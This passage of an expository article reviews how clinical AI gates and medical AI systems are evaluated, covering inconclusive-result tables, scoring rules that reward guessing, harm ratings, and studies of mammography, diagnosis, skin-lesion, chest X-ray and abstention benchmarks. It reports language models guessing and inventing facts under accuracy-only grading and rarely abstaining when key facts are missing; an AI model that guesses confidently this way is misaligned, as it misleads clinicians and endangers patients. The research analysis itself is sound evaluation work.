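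Finally, the errors need to be weighted by severity. A's 40 wrong passes might all involve stable patients with an overdue blood test, at a loss of 20 each, or 800 in total. If one of B's two wrong passes let through a recommendation of lisinopril for a pregnant patient, at the loss of 10,000 used earlier, that one error did far more harm than all 40 of A's.

### Unreadable scans and the 3×2 table

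Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests face the same difficulty when a test gives no clear answer. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, separate uninterpretable results, such as a blurred image, from intermediate ones, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. Some intermediate results are indeterminate, which means they do not change the probability of disease. For the lisinopril patient, a spoiled blood sample would give an uninterpretable result, and a potassium of 5.4 would be intermediate. The distinction affects what to do next, because a clinic can often repeat an uninterpretable test, but repeating an intermediate one may well give the same answer.

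The standard table for a diagnostic study has two rows, test positive and test negative, and two columns, disease present and disease absent. A 3×2 table adds a row for inconclusive results, so it has the same shape as System B's counts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) recommends reporting the three rows separately and adding a third column if the reference test is sometimes inconclusive too. A medical gate would need that column whenever experts cannot agree whether a recommendation was safe.

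Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a dissertation built on a 2012 BMJ paper with Schlattmann and Dewey, measured how much the extra row matters. The test was coronary CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries, and the reference was conventional angiography. The 120 eligible studies handled unreadable scans in very different ways, and only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to build both kinds of table.

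The team's 3×2 analysis used an "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts every unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient had the disease and as a false positive if not. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the test detects, fell from 98.2% to 92.7%. The area under the curve, a summary of how well the test separates diseased from healthy patients, fell from 0.99 to 0.93. The positive likelihood ratio, which compares how often diseased and healthy patients test positive, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, a positive scan would raise that chance to 90% with the first ratio and to 81% with the second.

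Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, objected that the rule makes a good test look worse than it is. They reanalysed the same 26 studies in several ways:

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
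| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count them as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Some researchers argue that an unreadable scan is a missing value. Leaving these scans out does not distort sensitivity or specificity if, within each group of patients, they would have shown the same mix of positives and negatives as the readable scans. In simulations built on that assumption, excluding them gave nearly correct figures. The intention-to-diagnose rule, which counts unreadable scans as errors, understated both sensitivity and specificity by about 12% when 10% of scans were unreadable.

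The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. A cardiologist with a readable scan wants to know how far to trust it, and 98% is the relevant sensitivity if the assumption holds. A hospital deciding whether to offer the scan needs to know how many patients will get a correct answer at all, and the lower figure is closer to that. Readers can calculate both figures from a 3×2 table.

However, the assumption behind exclusion fails for a gate, because a gate is designed to pick out the doubtful cases. One in five of the recommendations System B sent to review was unsafe, compared with one in 350 of those it passed. Its 99.5% is therefore weak evidence of how B would do if it had to decide every case itself.

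Two later studies of the same scan, in patients with a diseased aortic valve, show that accuracy can change independently of the figure that matters, the error rate among passed cases. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Including them cut accuracy from 87% to 66%, but 95% of the vessels that the scan cleared were healthy under either calculation, so the error rate among passed cases stayed at 5%.

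In *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography* (2022), 84 of 100 patients had at least one unreadable segment of artery. Treating every such segment as possible disease gave a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 11.4% and an accuracy of 38%. These figures imply that, as a gate, the scan had a pass share of 8% and made no errors among the patients it passed. Its fault was that it spared very few people a further test, but an accuracy of 38% suggests that it misleads doctors.

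Published studies often omit counts like these. Stahlmann and colleagues cite findings that 40% of coronary CT studies left out inconclusive results, and that only about a third of the diagnostic studies in a sample of systematic reviews reported them adequately.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models are tested on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that abstaining is never the best strategy under this rule. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They argue that this grading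 helps keep models guessing, because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks. Their argument rests on incentives, not on an experiment showing that models improve when the grading changes.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at t = 0.9. A model that is right with probability q expects to earn

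q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. It should therefore answer when its confidence is above the target and abstain otherwise. This is Chow's reject rule written as an exam.

We can score the two gates this way, counting a review as "I don't know". At a target of 0.98, the pass threshold in the renewal example, the penalty for each mistake is 49 points. System A gets 940 cases right and 60 wrong, for a score of −2,000. System B gets 746 right and 4 wrong, for a score of 550. B scores higher than A whenever the penalty is more than about 3.5 points, which corresponds to a target of roughly 0.78.

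Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. That objection is fair for a general benchmark, but a hospital testing a prescription gate knows its application and users. Kalai and colleagues also concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", since the scheme treats all mistakes as equally bad. A gate scored this way would receive the same penalty for a delayed renewal as for an injured patient.

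*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) provides a medical example of how scoring by accuracy can penalise caution. Basu gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, 301 questions that clinicians had written about real patient records. A second model marked each reply correct or incorrect and named the type of error. Its instructions classed a refusal as an omission, and therefore as incorrect.

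Basu then told the model to work in four explicit steps, including quoting the relevant entries from the record. Hallucinations, mostly invented facts, fell from 29 replies (9.6%) to 1 (0.3%). Omissions rose from 58.8% to 76.1%, and accuracy fell from 24.6% to 19.3%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the new prompt, even though the share of correct replies among those that were not omissions rose from about 60% to about 81%. If a correct answer earns one point and an omission earns zero, the new prompt scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than 0.44 of a point. Basu also considers the change safer, because an omission can lead a clinician to check the chart and a confident invention may not.

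How much safer depends on the kind of omission. The category includes empty and irrelevant replies as well as refusals, and the judge also failed a reply for giving only one of five recommended cancer screenings. A clinician might assume such a reply was complete and not review it.

Some refusals may have been right, because the model received at most 8,000 characters of each record. For about a fifth of the simplest questions, none of the main words in the clinician's reference answer appeared in that excerpt. "The record does not say" may have been the best available reply to some of those questions, but the judge would still have marked it incorrect.

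### Separate scores for correctness and harm

An AI system can reach a correct conclusion after making a dangerous decision. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages and asked AI systems to choose tests, treatments and next steps using only the evidence available at each stage. They rated every decision for validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). An unacceptable decision, such as ordering an unjustified test, may be nearly harmless, and a defensible treatment may carry a moderate risk.

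Of the runs on one hospital's heart patients that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Only 24.8% included a clinically unacceptable decision, so a validity score alone would have missed much of the potential harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest diagnostician for which the paper gives figures, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, and 35.2% of those included a potentially harmful decision. No patient was treated on the advice, so these ratings describe the harm it could have caused if followed.

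The most common failure in the hospital cases was omitting an urgent action. A wrongful block or a long wait for review is also an omission, so a score that counts only harmful actions would make a gate look safer the more recommendations it held back.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone rejects a decision. For 150 first errors, they either told the AI system only to reconsider or explained the problem and the right action. Telling it to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining fixed 73.6%. However, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases after an explanation, compared with 19.7% after an instruction to reconsider. An evaluator who recorded only "error fixed" or "not fixed" would have missed these new problems. A gate that returns proposals for revision, as Wu and colleagues' sentinel does,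 needs to check each revised proposal in full.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, use even more categories. They evaluate a system that drafts conditional treatment plans, such as what to do if a biopsy rules out a recurrence. Several of them work for Medlinker, which developed the system. In one test, the team wrote 48 scenarios with six requirements each. Three AI judges marked each requirement as a pass, a clear gap, in need of clinical review, not applicable, or not assessable.

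The plans met every requirement in 13 scenarios, had at least one clear gap in 12, and needed clinical review in 23. The success rate is 27% if the scenarios needing review count as failures, 52% if they are excluded, and 75% if they count as successes. The review group is large partly because a three-way split among the AI judges also counted as a need for review. When two physicians rated the same requirements, each agreed with the AI judges' consensus on only about 40% of them.

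Distinguishing "not applicable" from "not assessable" would be useful in scoring a gate. A renewal of a drug that needs no kidney test should not lose marks for lacking one. A lisinopril renewal does need the test, so a renewal without it has insufficient information and should be counted in the denominator.

### The case for a single score

There are still good reasons to prefer right-or-wrong scoring. A hospital comparing ten products needs a way to rank them, and with seven measures, each vendor can advertise the one on which its product does best. A shared rule, which the coronary CT literature lacked, also makes results comparable across studies.

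A gate that approves nothing, like Wu and colleagues' sentinel in its main run, makes no errors among passed cases, so a scoring rule that gives too much credit for abstention could rank it above every gate that approves anything. Counting non-answers as errors, as the intention-to-diagnose rule does, removes that credit. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (2019), which pooled individual patients' data, used this rule as a deliberate worst case.

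Finer categories are also harder to apply. In Chen and colleagues' pilot, ten annotators judged whether 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge rated half of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% that way. Basu began with four categories but switched to two because the scoring counted every "partial" answer as incorrect and accuracy fell sharply.

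Pass share reveals a gate that refuses everything, and assigning a loss to each review penalizes unnecessary abstention. Systems can be ranked by average loss per recommendation instead of accuracy. This average reflects how bad each mistake is, and it is 4.2 for System A and 0.72 for System B with a perfect reviewer. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the losses, but accuracy also involves a choice, since it implicitly gives an unsafe pass and a wrong block the same weight. If the evaluator publishes the counts, a hospital that disagrees with the weights can use its own.

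Graders also disagree when they score replies as right or wrong. In Basu's study, two clinicians scored the same 100 replies, and the lenient one accepted 26 while the strict one accepted 13. The low agreement on harm is a more serious problem, but leaving harm out would treat every error as equally harmful. It is better to have several clinicians rate severe cases and to publish how much their ratings differed.

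Accuracy compares A and B even though they pass very different shares of cases, which weakens the strongest argument for a common rule, that it makes gates comparable. Suppose a clinic has few reviewers and makes B pass 920 cases, as A does. B would have to take 220 from its review pile, where one in five is unsafe. If it could not tell those cases apart, 44 more unsafe recommendations would pass, for a total of 46, slightly more than A's 40. B's advantage would then come entirely from holding back the cases it cannot judge, and that advantage would disappear in a clinic with nobody to review them. A fair comparison therefore requires each gate's error rate at several pass shares, including the one the clinic's reviewers can support.

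## Tests on recorded cases

Researchers can run a gate on past cases with known answers to measure its error rate at several pass shares. This puts no patient at risk, and they can change the thresholds freely. But the patients have already been treated, and no clinician saw the gate's output.

### Two thresholds for mammograms

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues ran an early large test of their two-threshold gate on mammograms from the German screening programme. They developed the AI on exams from six screening sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites. Cancers were far more common in this test set than in real screening, so the team weighted the results to match the real population. Vara, the company behind the system, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

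Two radiologists read every mammogram in the programme, and the team compared the gate with one of them. A single radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that the pair found (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women (specificity). The AI did worse on both measures when it decided every case, at 84.6% and 91.3%. In the simulated gate, the AI decided only the exams it was confident about, and the radiologist's original reading decided the rest. This combination had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, and it correctly set aside 63.0% of exams as normal. It could beat either alone because the AI outperformed radiologists on the exams where it was confident. The safety net for confident positives also caught cancers that one of the two radiologists had missed.

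Moving the thresholds changes the balance. In this table, each setting's first percentage is the share of cancers that score above the lower threshold, and its second is the share of normal exams that score below the upper one. Both come from the data the team used to choose the thresholds.

| Setting | Correctly set aside as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
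| 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 97% and 98% (main result) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The best row depends on how heavily a screening programme weighs missed cancers, false alarms and radiologists' time. In the main setting, about 3% of cancers score below the lower threshold and pass as normal. If 0.65% of screened women have a cancer that the two radiologists would find, roughly 3 cancers are missed per 10,000 passed exams, compared with 65 per 10,000 if every exam were passed.

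These figures cover only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists found. The data left out interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, so the test could not count it as an error if the AI passed the mammogram of a woman who later had one. Among six studies that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* reviewed, two counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted interval cancers. The omission matters for a gate because some interval cancers are already visible on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of them in hindsight. Leibig and colleagues also left out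 women without a later normal exam, such as those who dropped out of screening, because nobody had established whether they were healthy.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report the AI prepared and every safety-net warning, including the wrong ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the later German rollout accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw.

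### Rating the evidence and hiding the diagnosis

The mammography AI received the same four standard views of every woman. An AI that takes a history and orders tests may reach a diagnosis on much or little evidence, so its gate must also check whether the evidence is enough. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a gate and tested it on 1,605 recorded cases.

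The AI doctor is Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. In three of the four datasets, it questions a simulated patient, whose answers come from the record, and orders examinations, blood tests and scans. In the fourth, it reads a finished record. Once it has a diagnosis, the gate works in four steps:

1. A program deletes the diagnosis and the model's reasoning. It keeps the evidence, such as the history, test results and scan reports.
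2. The same model reads this evidence afresh and rates whether it is sufficient for a diagnosis, on five levels from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The model writes no text. The program reads the raw score that the model gives each level.
3. The program repeats the rating with three inputs that have no content, to measure which levels the model favours anyway, and subtracts that tendency.
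4. The five levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The final score is their average, weighted by the corrected probabilities.

If ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for level i, and bᵢ is its average raw score for that level on the empty inputs, the corrected probability is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ − bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ − bⱼ),

and the final score is 0.25p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 0.75p₄ + p₅. A case with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the top three levels would score 0.875.

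The program hides the diagnosis so that a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot raise the score. It reads probabilities because stated numbers were too coarse. When the team asked the model to write down a probability, more than 60% of cases in one dataset received either 1.0 or 0.95, so the cut-off for passing half the cases fell within a large group of cases with the same score.

### Setting the threshold on local data

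Each hospital sets the threshold from its own records. It ranks a calibration set, here 120 to 300 cases with known diagnoses, by score and uses the middle case's score as the threshold, so about half of future cases should pass. The team fixed this share in advance. When they instead searched the calibration set for the threshold that passed the most cases, the gate met its target much less often on new cases.

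The gate then qualifies only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of correct diagnoses is at least 95% in the passed half of the calibration set. A gate with 52 correct diagnoses out of 52 just qualifies, but one with 59 out of 60 does not, because its lower limit is 92.9%. With 150 passed cases, a gate can still qualify if up to three diagnoses are wrong.

If the gate fails, the hospital can run every consultation five times and pass the cases on which the five diagnoses agree most. This is suitable only when the history and test results are already complete. If that version fails too, every case goes to human review.

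Qiu and colleagues randomly split each dataset into a calibration set and a test set 200 times. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses in the passed half after a single consultation, and the results across the 200 splits.

| Dataset | Cases | Correct among passed | Every case sent to human review | Qualified, then missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute illnesses (MIRA-v2) | 551 | 98.9% | 1% | 0% |
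| Acute abdominal pain (CDM) | 599 | 96.7% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Mixed specialties (VivaBench) | 274 | 55.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 181 | 98.9% | 72% | 0% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 181 | 94.5% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Liver cancer, all imaging removed | 181 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

In the acute illnesses, the model was right in 84.0% of all cases and in 273 of the 276 that passed (98.91%, confidence interval 96.9% to 99.6%). The gate sent 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses to human review, where they made up almost a third of the cases. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis from the reviewing clinician by default. When a gate based on the probability of the model's own wording passed the same share of cases, only 89.8% of the passed diagnoses were right. Agreement among five consultations matched the 98.91% but took about five times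 as much computation.

### Why cases went to clinicians

For abdominal pain, the share correct among passed cases was 96.7%, above the target but too close to it to qualify reliably. In 82.5% of the divisions, the protocol moved on to five consultations per case, which raised the share to 99.0%.

One error in this dataset shows a drawback of hiding the diagnosis. A patient had acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, but the ultrasound lacked some of the usual signs. The model diagnosed biliary colic, pain from gallstones without inflammation, in the first consultation and cholecystitis in the other four. The evidence scored 0.853, so the first, wrong diagnosis passed. The evidence was sufficient, but the model misread it, and a rating that ignores the diagnosis cannot detect that.

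The mixed-specialty cases were too hard for the model, which was right in fewer than half of them and in only 55.5% of the half that passed. Two stronger models raised the second figure to 81.0% and 86.1%, still below the team's relaxed target of 90%. In one case of tuberculosis of the nervous system, three of the five consultations obtained a positive tuberculosis test from the spinal fluid, yet each ended in a different wrong diagnosis. Neither rating the evidence nor repeating the consultation could fix such errors, so sending every case to a clinician was the right response.

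The liver dataset comes closest to a test of missing information. Pathologists had confirmed hepatocellular carcinoma in 156 of its 181 patients and a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver in the other 25. With full records, the model was right in 90 of the 91 passed cases. After the team deleted the radiologists' conclusions but kept their descriptions of the images, it was right in 86. With all imaging reports removed, leaving only age, sex and blood tests, it was right in 77. Accuracy over the whole dataset fell from 92.3% to 79.0%, which is lower than the 86.2% that a program would have scored by answering "hepatocellular carcinoma" for every patient.

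Even the result with full records is less impressive than it looks. All the passed cases were hepatocellular carcinoma, and the model was no more accurate overall than a simple keyword search for cancer terms in the imaging reports. The model seems to have relied heavily on diagnoses that radiologists had already made.

The team ranked each version of the records separately and passed the top half, however poor the evidence was. Only the qualifying test stopped the gate from passing cases without imaging. The score did seem to detect isolated gaps, since none of the six patients in the full dataset who had no imaging reports or no blood tests passed. The experiment did not test what would happen if a hospital fixed its threshold on complete records and its imaging feed then broke down. The scores might fall far enough to stop most passes, but a hospital should test this before relying on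 it.

The rate of full review with complete liver records was high because only 60 calibration cases passed each time, so few that a single error would disqualify the gate. A larger calibration set would probably have let this gate qualify more often.

A 95% target also permits one wrong diagnosis in 20 among passed cases, whereas the pass threshold in the renewal example permitted at most a 1 in 50 chance of error. When the team raised the target to 98%, the protocol sent every case to clinicians in 85.5% of the divisions for the acute illnesses and 88.5% for abdominal pain. Because the 200 divisions reuse the same patients, they test how stable the procedure is but are not equivalent to tests at 200 hospitals. The same model played the doctor, rated the evidence and marked the answers, and in three datasets it also played the patient. The marking seems sound, at least for the acute illnesses,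 where a separate model agreed with 99.5% of the verdicts.

### Passing more than half

Reviewers may not have time for half of all cases. Two other tests from 2026 give a sense of error rates at higher pass shares. The system in *CRS-Triage*, one of the two, rates how urgently emergency patients need care. At a pass share of 80%, 17.1% of the passed ratings in one dataset were wrong, and 5.3% were under-triage, meaning that the system rated the patient's need as less urgent than it was. The other tested ways of choosing which cases to pass did worse.

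*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a gate that passed 72.3% of cases. The AI's recommendations were correct in 84.4% of those cases, compared with 71.5% of all cases. The gate would have stopped 60.4% of the 1,425 errors and let about 560 through. The paper does not claim that the gate improves clinical workflow. Neither gate would come close to the 95% target while passing these shares of cases.

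### A different camera and different patients

A threshold may also stop working when the equipment or the patients change. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a system mostly on dermoscopic images, which are close-ups that dermatologists take with a special magnifier. They then applied it without adjustment to 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil. The system chooses among four diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), ordinary moles and benign keratosis (a harmless growth).

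The policy combines signs of doubt, including low confidence and a long list of diagnoses the system cannot rule out, into one risk score. At low risk, the AI's classification stands, which corresponds to a pass, though Shakir and colleagues intend the system for use under a specialist's supervision. Medium-risk cases go to a specialist for review, and the system defers high-risk cases as too unreliable to classify.

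| | Original images | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Specialist review | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Deferral | 20.6% | 41.4% |
| Error rate among passed cases | 2.1% | 7.0% |

As it should, the policy passed about a third as many cases on the smartphone photographs as on the original images and deferred twice as many. However, the cases it passed were wrong more than three times as often. A stricter threshold, set to pass only a quarter of the original images, passed 7.6% of the smartphone photographs, and 6.2% of those were still wrong. A simpler gate that used confidence alone did worse, with an error rate of 14.3% among the photographs it passed.

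A clinic would notice the fall in pass share within days, because counting passes does not require knowing the right answers. It would notice the rise in errors only after someone had checked the diagnoses. A sudden change in pass share is therefore a useful warning and a reason to retest the gate on local cases.

The two image sets also differed in their mix of diseases. Basal cell carcinoma made up 5% of the original images and 61% of the smartphone photographs, while moles fell from 70% to 18%. To remove this effect, the team repeatedly drew equal numbers of each diagnosis from both sets. The gap in performance, on a measure that gives each diagnosis equal weight, shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 points. The mix of diseases thus explains part of the decline, but the rest could come from the camera, the patients or the way doctors took the pictures. The mix of diseases also mattered in the liver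 study. When Qiu and colleagues added patients so that bile duct cancer made up over a third of the cases, the share of passed cases that were correct fell to 88.3%, even with full records.

Unfamiliar diseases are a further risk. Shakir and colleagues tested whether the system could detect that 362 images showed skin conditions outside its four diagnoses. Its confidence separated these images from familiar cases no better than chance, and the best of the three measures did only slightly better. A gate that relies on such measures could pass a wrong diagnosis when a patient has a condition the system does not cover.

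### Normal chest X-rays

A gate's results on chest X-rays vary between populations. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, nine of them retrospective, of AI that sorts out normal X-rays without a radiologist. The average pass share was 42.3%, and the pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and the risk of bias as high in five of the studies.

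The average pass share of 42.3% is a poor guide for any one clinic, because the individual figures run from 15.0% to 99.8%. It equals the plain mean of the 12 datasets, although the review calls it a weighted average. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77%. The review also appears to list the wrong pass share for a Danish study. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* confirms that the listed 28.0% is the study's specificity, and the counts in the review imply a pass share of about 8.5%.

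Those counts, most of which the reviewers reconstructed from published percentages, also allow a calculation of the errors among passed cases. Five of the studies give very different pictures:

| Setting | Pass share | Error rate among passed cases | Share of abnormal X-rays that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 99.8% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
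| Hospitals, Netherlands | 53.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Hospital, Singapore | 28.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Hospitals, United Kingdom | 15.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The Indian system passed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Its error rate among passed cases was still very low because so few X-rays in that dataset were abnormal. Passing every X-ray unread would have given an error rate of only 0.3%. The Singapore system caught nearly all abnormal X-rays, but one in 20 of the X-rays it passed was abnormal because most of the patients were ill. A hospital that copied a threshold from a screening programme could therefore have a far higher rate of wrong passes than the programme reported.

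These studies take their right answers from radiologists' reports, which can be wrong. If the AI and the reference radiologist both overlook a tumour, the study counts the pass as correct. In the Danish study, the reports from routine care had identified only 72.3% of the X-rays that the researchers classed as abnormal. Following patients for a year or two would reveal some of these shared mistakes, as interval cancers do in breast screening.

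*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a safeguard for letting AI report normal X-rays by itself in the United Kingdom, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. The treating clinician could ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the AI reported as normal. How much this safeguard helps depends on how often clinicians would doubt a normal report, which old X-rays can't show.

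### Withholding poor predictions from a simulated clinician

One way around this limitation is to simulate the clinician as well. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) did so in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One AI model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether they would return within 30 days. An auditor, a separate model trained to spot predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain, selected which ones to block by withholding them.

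The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, and two rules determined when a simulated clinician would change them. The clinician always accepted a visible prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or came in with a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. In both groups, the clinician changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome. The table gives each arrangement's area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the result for the best of three kinds of auditor.

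| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Auditor withholds some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Withholding predictions helped at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the AI, but reduced accuracy at triage, where the AI was better. At discharge in Boston, the clinicians did best with no AI. Discharge at Vanderbilt was the only setting where the filtered predictions beat both the clinician alone and the clinician with every prediction. A hospital should therefore compare the AI with its own clinicians before adding an auditor, because if the AI is less accurate, switching it off may be the simplest remedy.

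Withholding predictions did the most harm when the AI was very accurate. The team simulated such an AI by looking up the right answer and giving it 95% of the time. At triage in Vanderbilt, clinicians scored 0.941 when they saw all its predictions, but only 0.842 with the best auditor. The simulated AI made its errors at random, so an auditor had little pattern to learn and mostly withheld good advice.

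These results are limited evidence of safety because the simulated clinician never accepts a prediction that a patient is less ill. The AI can therefore cause false alarms but not false reassurance, which is the more dangerous error for a gate. The recorded outcomes also depend on the care patients received. If a nurse rated a patient as urgent and quick treatment prevented a collapse, the rating looks like a mistake in the record.

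Real clinicians would also learn from the auditor's behaviour. They might start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or assume that any prediction they see has been checked and accept it too readily. This automation bias would become more dangerous if the patient population changed and nobody updated the auditor, because wrong predictions would get through to clinicians who had stopped questioning them. Brown and colleagues propose a trial in which some clinicians see every prediction, some see a filtered set and some see none.

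## Tests of whether AI systems recognise insufficient information

The evidence score in Qiu and colleagues' gate can show that a case has too little evidence for a diagnosis, but not why. A blurred scan and a missing blood test could get the same low score, even though they require different responses.

### Five problems and five responses

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable input | A damaged blood sample gives no usable potassium reading | Repeat the test |
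| Missing data | The last potassium result is three years old | Ask the patient, fetch the result or order a test |
| Conflicting records | The clinic's list says a doctor stopped lisinopril in March, but the pharmacy dispensed it in May | Reconcile the two records |
| Case outside the system's scope | The request is for a child, and the system covers only adults | Refuse to answer and return the request to the ordinary queue |
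| Medical ambiguity | The record is complete, but specialists could reasonably disagree about continuing the drug | Send the case to an expert |

Sending a badly blurred scan straight to a radiologist can waste time, because the radiologist may be no better than the software at reading it. The clinic should repeat the scan first. Nurses and pharmacists can often repeat a test, ask a question or compare two lists, which leaves doctors free for cases that need their judgement.

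Software can easily find a blank field, but when two records contradict each other, there may be no blank field to find. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between ambiguous requests, which contain their competing readings, and requests that lack a necessary fact, which may look perfectly clear. Patients often leave out necessary facts because they don't know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with AI systems, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had attributed it to genetics.

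### Exam questions with a fact removed

The simplest test deletes a fact from an exam question and gives the model a way to decline to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, did this with about 1,000 questions each from MedQA, a collection of US licensing-exam questions, and the AMBOSS question bank. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each question: the original and one without its most informative fact, each with and without an option to abstain. A language model selected the fact to delete.

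On the AMBOSS questions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never abstained, whether or not the key fact was included. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstained on 56% of complete questions and 66% of questions without the key fact, so the missing fact made little difference.

Human annotators looked at 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38. The Qwen model abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

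The test probably understates how well the models recognise missing information. Its prompt stated that exactly one option was correct and asked the model to do its best to select it. The benchmark's accuracy score also still counted the original answer to a shortened question as correct, which created the same incentive to guess as the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Even with the option to abstain, GPT-4.1 picked the original answer to 65% of the shortened questions, compared with 82% of the complete ones.

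In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) deleted the correct answer instead of a fact and added an "I abstain" option. Models hardly ever chose it. The test measures whether a model will reject a set of options with no correct answer, which is not quite the same as noticing a gap in a patient's record.

### When the missing fact does not matter

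MedAbstain tests whether models abstain when an important fact is missing, but many gaps are harmless. For example, CHADS₂ scores the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk, so once a patient has two points, a missing item can't change that result.

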